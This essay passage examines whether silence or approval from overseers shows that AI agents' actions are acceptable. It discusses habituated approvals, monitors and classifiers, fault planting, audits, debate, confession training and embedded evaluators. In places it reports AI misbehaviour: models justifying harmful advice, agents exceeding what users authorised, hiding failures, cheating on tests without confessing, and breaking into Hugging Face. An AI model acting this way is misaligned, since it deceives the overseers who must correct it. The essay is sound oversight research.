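Under one proposed test, an influence is suspect if whoever exerts it would be unwilling to disclose it. Anthropic uses a version of this test in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave.

The test handles trickery well. The booking assistant's question about the weather in New York would stop working if the assistant added that the booking tool had failed and that users gave bad ratings when they heard about errors. An honest argument still works after this kind of disclosure. For example, an agent can tell a user that it wants her to approve removing a software test, and show her that the program no longer contains the feature the test checked.

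Open pressure passes the test, however. A teenager nagging for a phone will readily admit the purpose of the nagging, and people being guilt-tripped often know it. Telling people about an influence may not free them from it either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that users may be unable to resist forming an attachment to a social robot even when they know what it is, just as people grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. They think the effect is stronger with a physical robot than with a character on a screen, so it may be weaker for chatbots.

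The test can also make harmless influence look suspect. A doctor might not want to tell a frightened patient that she had presented his prognosis to sound hopeful, although he might be grateful if he knew. Blumenthal-Barby's question about what the person himself would think works better here, because the answer does not depend on whether the doctor is embarrassed.

A more serious difficulty is that a model shaped by selection may have nothing it is unwilling to disclose. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write private reasoning before it answered, and the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if a model describes its motives that favourably, asking whether it would be willing to disclose them will reveal little.

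Someone other than the model can apply the test instead, by telling users what the model did and asking whether they still approve. For the failed booking, this would mean showing users the error message and letting them rate the conversation again. The test is harder to apply when the influence has changed what a person believes. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the users who appeared to adopt false beliefs continued to express them and did not express regret. A man who has become convinced that his colleagues are stalking him may not change his rating when a researcher tells him that the chatbot was only agreeing with him.

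## The means to object: time, cost and defaults

An overseer may see what an agent is doing, understand it, rightly judge it unacceptable, and still not object. Suppose an accountant reads in an agent's log that it is about to email the payroll file to a supplier. She may wait because she expects the agent to ask before it sends anything. The agent may send the email before she finds the stop button, or she may hesitate to halt a job that her manager is waiting for. In each case the log contains no objection, just as it would if the file had been a harmless invoice.

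Simmons used a board meeting to illustrate his five conditions for deciding when a silent person has agreed. The conditions also help explain why someone who disagrees might stay silent.

### Knowing that silence will count

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before each command or run commands without asking. Doing nothing blocks a command under the first setting but allows it under the second, so a user who has forgotten which setting is on doesn't know whether her silence will stop a command.

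The setting can also change without the user deciding to change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would run in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky reviews commands in place of the user. Anthropic promised an in-product notice to people who had never chosen a setting.

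People often overlook such notices. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks to complete with AI agents set up to behave as if an attacker had compromised them. Some participants saw a single warning about risks at the start, and only 24% of them noticed it. When later asked whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of this group said yes or were unsure, compared with 25% of people who got an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the deception.

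Most of these people noticed nothing, so the study doesn't show how often someone who spots a problem keeps quiet about it. But one participant said they had been "more focused on solving problems", which suggests that a person who has handed a job to an agent may not think she is being asked for approval.

Earlier approvals can also be mistaken for consent to a new action. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* describes Simmons's distinction between giving consent and doing something that merely indicates that one would consent if asked. A user who has approved ten deletions would probably approve an eleventh of the same kind, but she hasn't yet done so. Anthropic's classifier sometimes misses this difference. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user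 wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action.

### A deadline before the action takes effect

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, certain detailed rules adopted by the European Commission take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of being notified. Either institution can extend the period by another three months. Both institutions know that their silence will count, when the period ends and how to object, so Simmons could accept their silence as consent.

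Agents rarely give their overseers an announced deadline for objecting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes in late September. During such a stretch, the deadline for objecting to each action is the moment the agent carries it out, and nobody announces it. A user who returns after half an hour is too late to prevent what the agent has already done.

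A reviewer who objects after an action has been taken may still be able to undo it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents on its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, appeared to be irreversible. The estimate is uncertain because a Claude model judged each action without seeing the sequence it belonged to. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer, and an objection to those is useful only if it comes beforehand.

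The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the same problem with self-driving cars. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that when road markings are missing or damaged, a human can intervene successfully only if she has enough time to react and an interface that helps her do so.

People sometimes have time to object and don't use it. Programmers normally propose a change and let a colleague review it before merging it into shared code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 merged changes written by agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. The sample is small, and some programmers may have read the changes elsewhere.

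### What an objection costs

Pressing a stop button takes a second, but the overseer then has to work out what the agent left half finished, explain what she wanted instead and wait for it to start again. The effort grows with the number of steps. Anthropic found that humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on its API for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

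An objection can also damage the overseer's standing at work. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data.

An overseer is rarely certain of her judgment, even when it is correct, so what she loses by objecting affects how sure she needs to be. Suppose that stopping an agent takes an hour of work, and that repairing the damage from an unacceptable action would take the company 100 hours. The company would want her to stop the agent whenever the chance of a bad action was above 1%. But if she loses the hour herself and only two of the 100 hours of repair would fall on her, then considering only her own time, she would wait until she was more than 50% sure. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the payroll email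 is a mistake, she will stay silent, although the company would much rather she objected.

Simmons counts a board member who keeps quiet out of nervousness as consenting, but that consent is poor evidence that the member thought the plan was good. An overseer's silence is also poor evidence of approval if she keeps quiet to avoid annoying her manager.

Some overseers have no power to stop anything. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group whose members could complain, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

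### Justified trust or habit

Even when an agent asks for permission, the user's approval may be no more informative than silence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure from the company was 93%.

Careful review and random rejection can both produce this rate. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, three of them dangerous. One reads carefully and rejects the three dangerous requests, while the other rejects three at random. Both approve 97%, but the careful user's approvals are excellent evidence of safety and the other user's are no evidence.

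Some of Anthropic's data support the more flattering explanation that people sometimes intervene less because the agent is doing better. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company also accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

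Experienced users also seem to change how they supervise rather than give up supervision. As users gain experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions they let run without any manual approval rises from about 20% to more than 40%, while the share of turns (stretches of the agent's work) they interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, says instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

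The increase shows that at least some experienced users are still watching. It doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes they catch, since a user may interrupt only to add an afterthought. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also have supervised differently from the start.

Other evidence suggests that users approve permission prompts out of habit. They reject only 3% of these prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command.

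An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have wrongly come to trust the agent, or grown tired of reading.

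The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to argue for its new default.

If real users behaved like the testers, their approvals would be very weak evidence that a request is acceptable. Suppose that 1% of requests are unacceptable, and that users reject 13.6% of those and 3% of the acceptable ones. By the earlier formula for silence as evidence, an approval lowers the probability that a request is unacceptable only from 1% to about 0.9%.

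Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something repeated, affected computer users long before AI agents. In a field experiment, *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied the wording and layout of a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily the more the dialog looked like an ordinary software licence agreement. Hossain and colleagues argue that requests from agents have the same problem.

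Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces, is a different problem, and it can affect someone seeing a system's advice for the first time. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. They had looked at the images, and some would presumably have given the right answer without the suggestions.

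Showing people fewer prompts might help them pay attention to the ones that remain. Cursor, whose coding tool also reviews actions automatically, reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user, but this doesn't show whether users read the remaining requests more carefully. The programmer Simon Willison agrees with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

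### Harm that nobody reports

Companies and regulators often rely on complaints to learn what went wrong. Doctors in many countries, for example, have long been able to report suspected side effects to a drug regulator. But for a report to be made, the patient has to notice a symptom and mention it, and the doctor has to suspect the drug instead of the illness and find time to fill in a form.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's review *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) compared the number of reactions reported with the number researchers had found by other means. Across 37 studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, if a drug had 30 reports, about 500 patients would have had the reaction. The review is 20 years old and the share varied between studies, so multiplying a count of reports by 17 won't reliably give the true number.

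If an AI company likewise learned of only 6% of its system's errors, the earlier rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7% after 3,000 cases without a complaint. The company might learn of even fewer errors, because a chatbot's user has no doctor to ask whether the answer caused the problem.

The people an AI system affects are often not its users. When the accountant's agent emails the payroll file, the employees whose salaries are in it have no log to read and no stop button, and they may never find out. The EDPS notes that people may not know an automated system made a decision about them, which gives power to whoever runs it. A rejected job applicant may receive a polite email and assume that a manager read her application. She has no reason to complain that a program misread her employment history, because she doesn't know the program exists.

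Such people fail Simmons's first condition, since nobody has told them there is anything to accept or reject. Their silence doesn't authorise the decision, and it isn't evidence that the decision was fair. When a company reports "no complaints from applicants", this mostly shows that the applicants didn't know what to complain about.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

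- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

An overseer who can override or stop the system has a way to object. But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time she must have before a decision takes effect, and it doesn't protect her from an angry manager. Another article partly addresses this by requiring deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

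In one case the Act requires explicit confirmation, so the absence of an objection isn't enough. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider the second check disproportionate.

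Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under EU product safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

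*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But the bias also depends on tiredness, workload and whether overseers are accountable for their decisions, which the deployer has more control over. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty, although it doesn't say so. They also warn that a provider could treat its duty as just giving notice. The experience of Anthropic's testers, and of the people who overlooked Li and colleagues' warning, gives little reason to expect much from another notice.

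Enforcement would be difficult even with a stricter reading. One wrong decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, so a court would probably need an expert to examine many decisions, for example by checking time stamps for signs that the overseer approved them too quickly to have read them. In some cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but an overseer might still reasonably consider the selection fair. If she lets it stand, her silence could reflect automation bias or her own judgement, and the record may look the same either way.

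## What can replace silence as a sign of approval

A log without objections looks the same whether the overseer checked the agent's work or was away. Better evidence of approval would be hard for an absent, confused or misled person to produce. Three medical safeguards have counterparts in AI oversight. Asking patients to explain back what they were told is like testing whether an overseer understands an action. A patient's affirmative assent is like an overseer's approval of one specific action, and ethics committees are like outside reviewers. Engineers can also plant faults to see whether the overseer finds them.

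### Asking overseers to explain an action back

Many doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back. After explaining an operation, they ask the patient to describe it in the patient's own words. If the patient gets something wrong, they explain it differently and ask again. In *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures*, Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of ways to help patients understand what they agree to. All three methods that combined a conversation with teach-back or a short test significantly improved understanding, compared with six of 14 written methods. Three is a small number, but the result fits the common experience of discovering what you haven't understood when you try to explain it.

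A permission prompt could do something similar. Before a user approves an email, the program could ask her what data the attachment contains and who will receive it. A user who clicks "allow" out of habit often wouldn't know the answers. The approval study by Hossain and colleagues linked better comprehension with fewer unsafe approvals. But the researchers varied only the display, so the study doesn't show that asking questions would improve decisions.

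When a patient misunderstands a serious risk, a doctor should make some effort to explain it again, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A medical researcher can also recruit a different participant. Similarly, when an overseer fails a comprehension check, a company can improve the explanation or give the decision to a colleague who knows the subject.

The check's questions and correct answers have to come from a record that the agent did not write. Otherwise, if the agent wrongly says that a deleted test was obsolete, the user could pass the check by repeating the mistake. An overseer may also understand an action without being able to judge it. The hospital manager who cannot program could explain that the agent will rewrite the scheduling software, but that doesn't help her find the error that books two patients into one operating theatre.

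### Approving one specific action

The US Department of Health and Human Services says that a signed form is not an adequate consent process by itself, because consent is a continuing exchange of information. Under American research rules, researchers must revise the consent process when they learn of new risks. In some studies, they must also promise to tell participants about findings that could affect their willingness to continue.

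By the same reasoning, a user who approves an agent's plan has not approved a later payment that the plan never mentioned. Hossain and colleagues designed their approval system around this point. It shows the user the exact file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's description of them. An approval covers only those details, so the system checks again if the agent then changes the recipient. If the record has gaps, the monitor behind the display reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

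In another test, without human participants, this monitor detected 89.2% of 120 rule-breaking actions. Using it to block actions reduced the unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. For the 13 actions the monitor missed, a user relying on its summaries would have seen nothing on her screen that pointed out the problem.

A click on "approve" may be as uninformative as silence. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so explicit approval is not enough for good oversight.

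Requiring explicit approval still has one advantage over relying on silence: no action proceeds when nobody answers. Suppose an agent proposes 100 unacceptable actions. The overseer is away for 30 of them, and she recognises and rejects 40% of the other 70. If silence lets an action proceed, she stops 28. If each action needs her approval, the 30 proposed in her absence also wait, so 58 do not go ahead. Acceptable actions have to wait too, and the requirement does not stop the 42 unacceptable actions she approves. Someone has to test her to find out how many she wrongly approves.

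### Planting faults to measure the objection rate

Airports test baggage screeners on the job. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. If she misses it, the system shows her the miss. Her supervisors can see what share of these images she catches.

A company can test the people who oversee its AI system in the same way, by planting faults in the agent's work and counting the objections. If a reviewer objects to 20 of 50 planted faults, her estimated objection rate d is 40%. Fifty is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 54% by the Wilson method.

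These figures can go into the earlier formula for silence as evidence. If 10% of the agent's actions are bad and the reviewer objects to 2% of the good ones, the chance that an action is bad falls from 10% to 6.4% when she stays silent. Across the interval for d, the result lies between about 5.0% and 7.5%. To measure the false alarm rate, the company also needs to have her review work it has already verified as correct, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

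Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the planted faults and finds six real ones. If she catches real faults as often as planted ones, the program probably had about 6/0.4 = 15 real faults, of which about nine remain.

That assumption is the weak point of the method. Suppose 30 of the 50 planted faults were obvious and the reviewer caught 18 of them, or 60%. The other 20 were subtle and she caught two, or 10%. If nine in ten of the model's real faults are subtle, her objection rate on real faults is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. This is well below the interval of 28% to 54%, which accounts for sampling error but not for a mix of planted faults that differs from the real mix. The six real faults she found would then imply a total of about 40 instead of 15.

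Real faults may well be subtler than planted ones, because developers and training have already removed many of the obvious faults. An engineer who plants a fault also usually starts from mistakes she knows about. But if she deliberately chooses very difficult faults, they can be harder to detect than real ones.

It also matters when she plants the faults. If she edits a finished program just before the reviewer sees it, she tests whether the reviewer can recognise the fault, but not whether the agent would have left it out of its report or explained it away. To test that, she could plant the fault in a test environment before the agent starts work, for example by making a booking tool fail without telling the user, and then see whether the user ever objects.

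One way to get more realistic faults is to reuse the model's own mistakes that only a slow, expensive investigation uncovered. Another is to ask a second model to hide faults as well as it can. Planting faults may also make the reviewer more attentive, because people miss more when targets are rare. If so, the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. The company must remove every planted fault before the work goes into use, so tests on live records, such as prescriptions, should use copies.

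### Choosing what to audit at random

A random audit also covers cases where nobody objected, which an investigation of complaints misses. It uses the system's own faults, so it avoids the main problem with planted faults.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and the company picks 200 at random for a thorough check. The auditors find 16 unacceptable results, or 8%. This shows how often the agent fails, which no count of complaints could establish. Complaint records show that users objected to four of the 16, so the estimated objection rate for unacceptable results is 25%. With only 16 such results, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 10% to 49%.

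The agent should not be able to predict which tasks will be audited, so the company should choose them after the work is finished. The auditors should not know whether anyone complained, because knowing about a complaint would make them suspect a problem. They also need records that the agent could not have altered. In METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, the agents could have altered some of the transcripts.

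Random audits are poor at finding rare disasters. If 200 audits find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 1.5% by the rule of three, which is far too high for an agent that handles medicines. If auditors catch only half of the bad results, the limit doubles to 3%. The company can check a larger share of the risky tasks and correct for the oversampling when it calculates overall rates.

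### AI critics and debate

Thorough checks take time, and AI systems can do some of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code written by other models. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

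More recent systems can do some checks much better than an inattentive person. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, blocked most of the dangerous commands that its human testers approved, though it sometimes misread what a user had authorised. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's study of AI peer review suggest a worrying weakness in critics that check reports, since an agent can hide a failure by leaving it out.

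Critic models may also overrate work like their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None reached the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company asked such a model to choose between the model's draft and an employee's, it could receive the worse draft along with a favourable review. Using a critic from a different developer might help, although models trained on similar data may share some preferences. Planting faults in the work can measure how often a critic objects, as it can for a human reviewer.

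In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about passages that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. However, a tool confirmed for the judges which of the debaters' quotations came from the passage, and real overseers may not have that help.

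Engels and colleagues' more recent estimates are less encouraging. Debate did best of the four games they studied, but it failed nearly half the time when the gap in ability was large. Debate also needs a question with opposing answers. "Is this refund calculated correctly?" suits it better than "Is there anything wrong with this program?", because both debaters might overlook the refund when answering the broader question.

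### Training models to report their own faults

The agent often knows more about its failures than any critic does. Xu and colleagues' coding agents could answer most questions about what their reports left out. Requiring the agent to list its failures and shortcuts every time might therefore tell an overseer a lot that they wouldn't have known to ask about.

Ordinary training can discourage a model from admitting failures, because an admission may lower its score. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to remove this conflict by scoring the admission separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that describes where it broke its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's reward. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep its reward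 for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

The method worked fairly well on GPT-5 Thinking, a model from 2025. When it lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved its honesty. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in half of them, about 9%.

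A model can confess only the faults it has recognised. An agent that never thought about refunds will sincerely report that the billing program is finished. The grader must also be able to tell honest confessions from false ones, or training could reward convincing denials. A confession that lists no faults therefore has the same weakness as silence, and its value as evidence depends on how often the model would have confessed if something had been wrong.

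### Proofs that a computer can check

For some kinds of software, a company can make approval depend on a mathematical proof. An engineer states precisely what the program must or must not do, and the AI writes a proof that the program meets that statement. A small, separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if the AI has made a mistake or tried to bluff, however persuasive the AI's explanation sounds. An absent or tired overseer therefore cannot approve the software by accident.

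Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs it had found. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. There are too many such inputs for a reviewer to establish this by testing them.

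A proof covers only the statement the engineer asked for. A billing program can be provably free of memory errors and still leave out every refund. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and judge whether it matches what the customer needs. This usually takes much less time than reading the program, but it requires skill. If the agent writes both the program and the statement, it may prove something true but useless. Many tasks, such as writing a fair reference for a former employee, also have no precise statement to prove.

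### Outside reviewers inside AI companies

In the United States, a review board examines a medical study's plan and consent procedure in advance and can require researchers to tell participants more, so researchers do not decide alone whether their own studies are acceptable. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began giving outside reviewers access to their internal work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, but outsiders can examine that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and can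 use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

A reviewer who can publish disagreements is more useful than one who can only agree or keep quiet. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

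However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions were important, but readers often cannot check the reasons for those conclusions.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and their tasks and terms differ:

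| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
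| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR's task comes closest to measuring an objection rate, because it involves looking for real failures that raised no alarm, but it covers only one training run.

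Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, so readers can conclude nothing about those models if its report mentions no problem with them. But the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and didn't get.

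Apollo Research negotiated similar rights, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This helps readers tell whether a gap in a report means that Apollo found nothing, or that it could not look or could not say.

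Critics think the terms are too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She considers these conversations important because outsiders learn from them what they are missing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI's principles also give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security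 flaw but leaves the public uninformed for longer.

Even limited access can reveal what outside testing cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

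The biggest difference from a medical review board is that a board can block a study that needs its approval, while the announced arrangements let evaluators publish criticism but not stop a training run. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. Public disagreement still puts some pressure on a company, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

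### When an action needs no approval

This checking costs money and takes attention. With the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study, a typical decision took 33 seconds. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 agent actions a day would take a user more than nine hours, and by the afternoon she would probably be approving actions without reading them. A critic can reasonably say that requiring approval for every action would either stop people from using agents or produce thousands of approvals given without review.

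Medicine faces the same problem and relaxes consent when little is at stake. A doctor may not need to ask before looking closely at a mole on a patient's cheek, but she would ask before touching a sensitive part of his body. Under US federal regulations, review boards can waive consent for a study only if it involves no more than minimal risk, it would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards.

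These conditions carry over fairly well to agents. An agent could act without approval if a mistake would do little harm, the user could easily undo the action, nobody else's rights were at stake, and the user could review a record of it later.

| Action | Without approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests on an isolated copy of a program | Yes | A failure affects only the copy |
| Reformatting a document after saving the old version | Yes | The user can restore it |
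| Reading confidential files | Only if the agent cannot send data out | A leak cannot be undone |
| Emailing a customer or making a payment | No | It has effects outside the user's control |
| Rejecting a job applicant | No | It affects someone who is not overseeing the agent |
| Switching off a test, log or monitor | No | It makes later mistakes harder to notice |

Switching off a monitor shows why reversibility is not enough. The user can turn it back on in a second, but she may never learn what happened while it was off.

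Rules like these could save much of the work of reviewing. If Anthropic's estimate of the share of actions that are irreversible holds, the user with 1,000 actions a day would need to review only about eight, which would take less than five minutes. Even if other risks raised the number to 50, she would need less than half an hour, and could spend longer on the difficult ones.

Small actions can add up to a serious one, as they did in the invoice example. A waiver should therefore lapse when a later step would send the results elsewhere or make them hard to undo. The agent shouldn't decide which of its actions are minor, just as medical researchers don't grant their own waivers. Random audits can show whether the exempt actions are harmless. In the meantime, the company should record them as exempt from approval, not as approved, and should not train the agent on them as if someone had judged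 them good.
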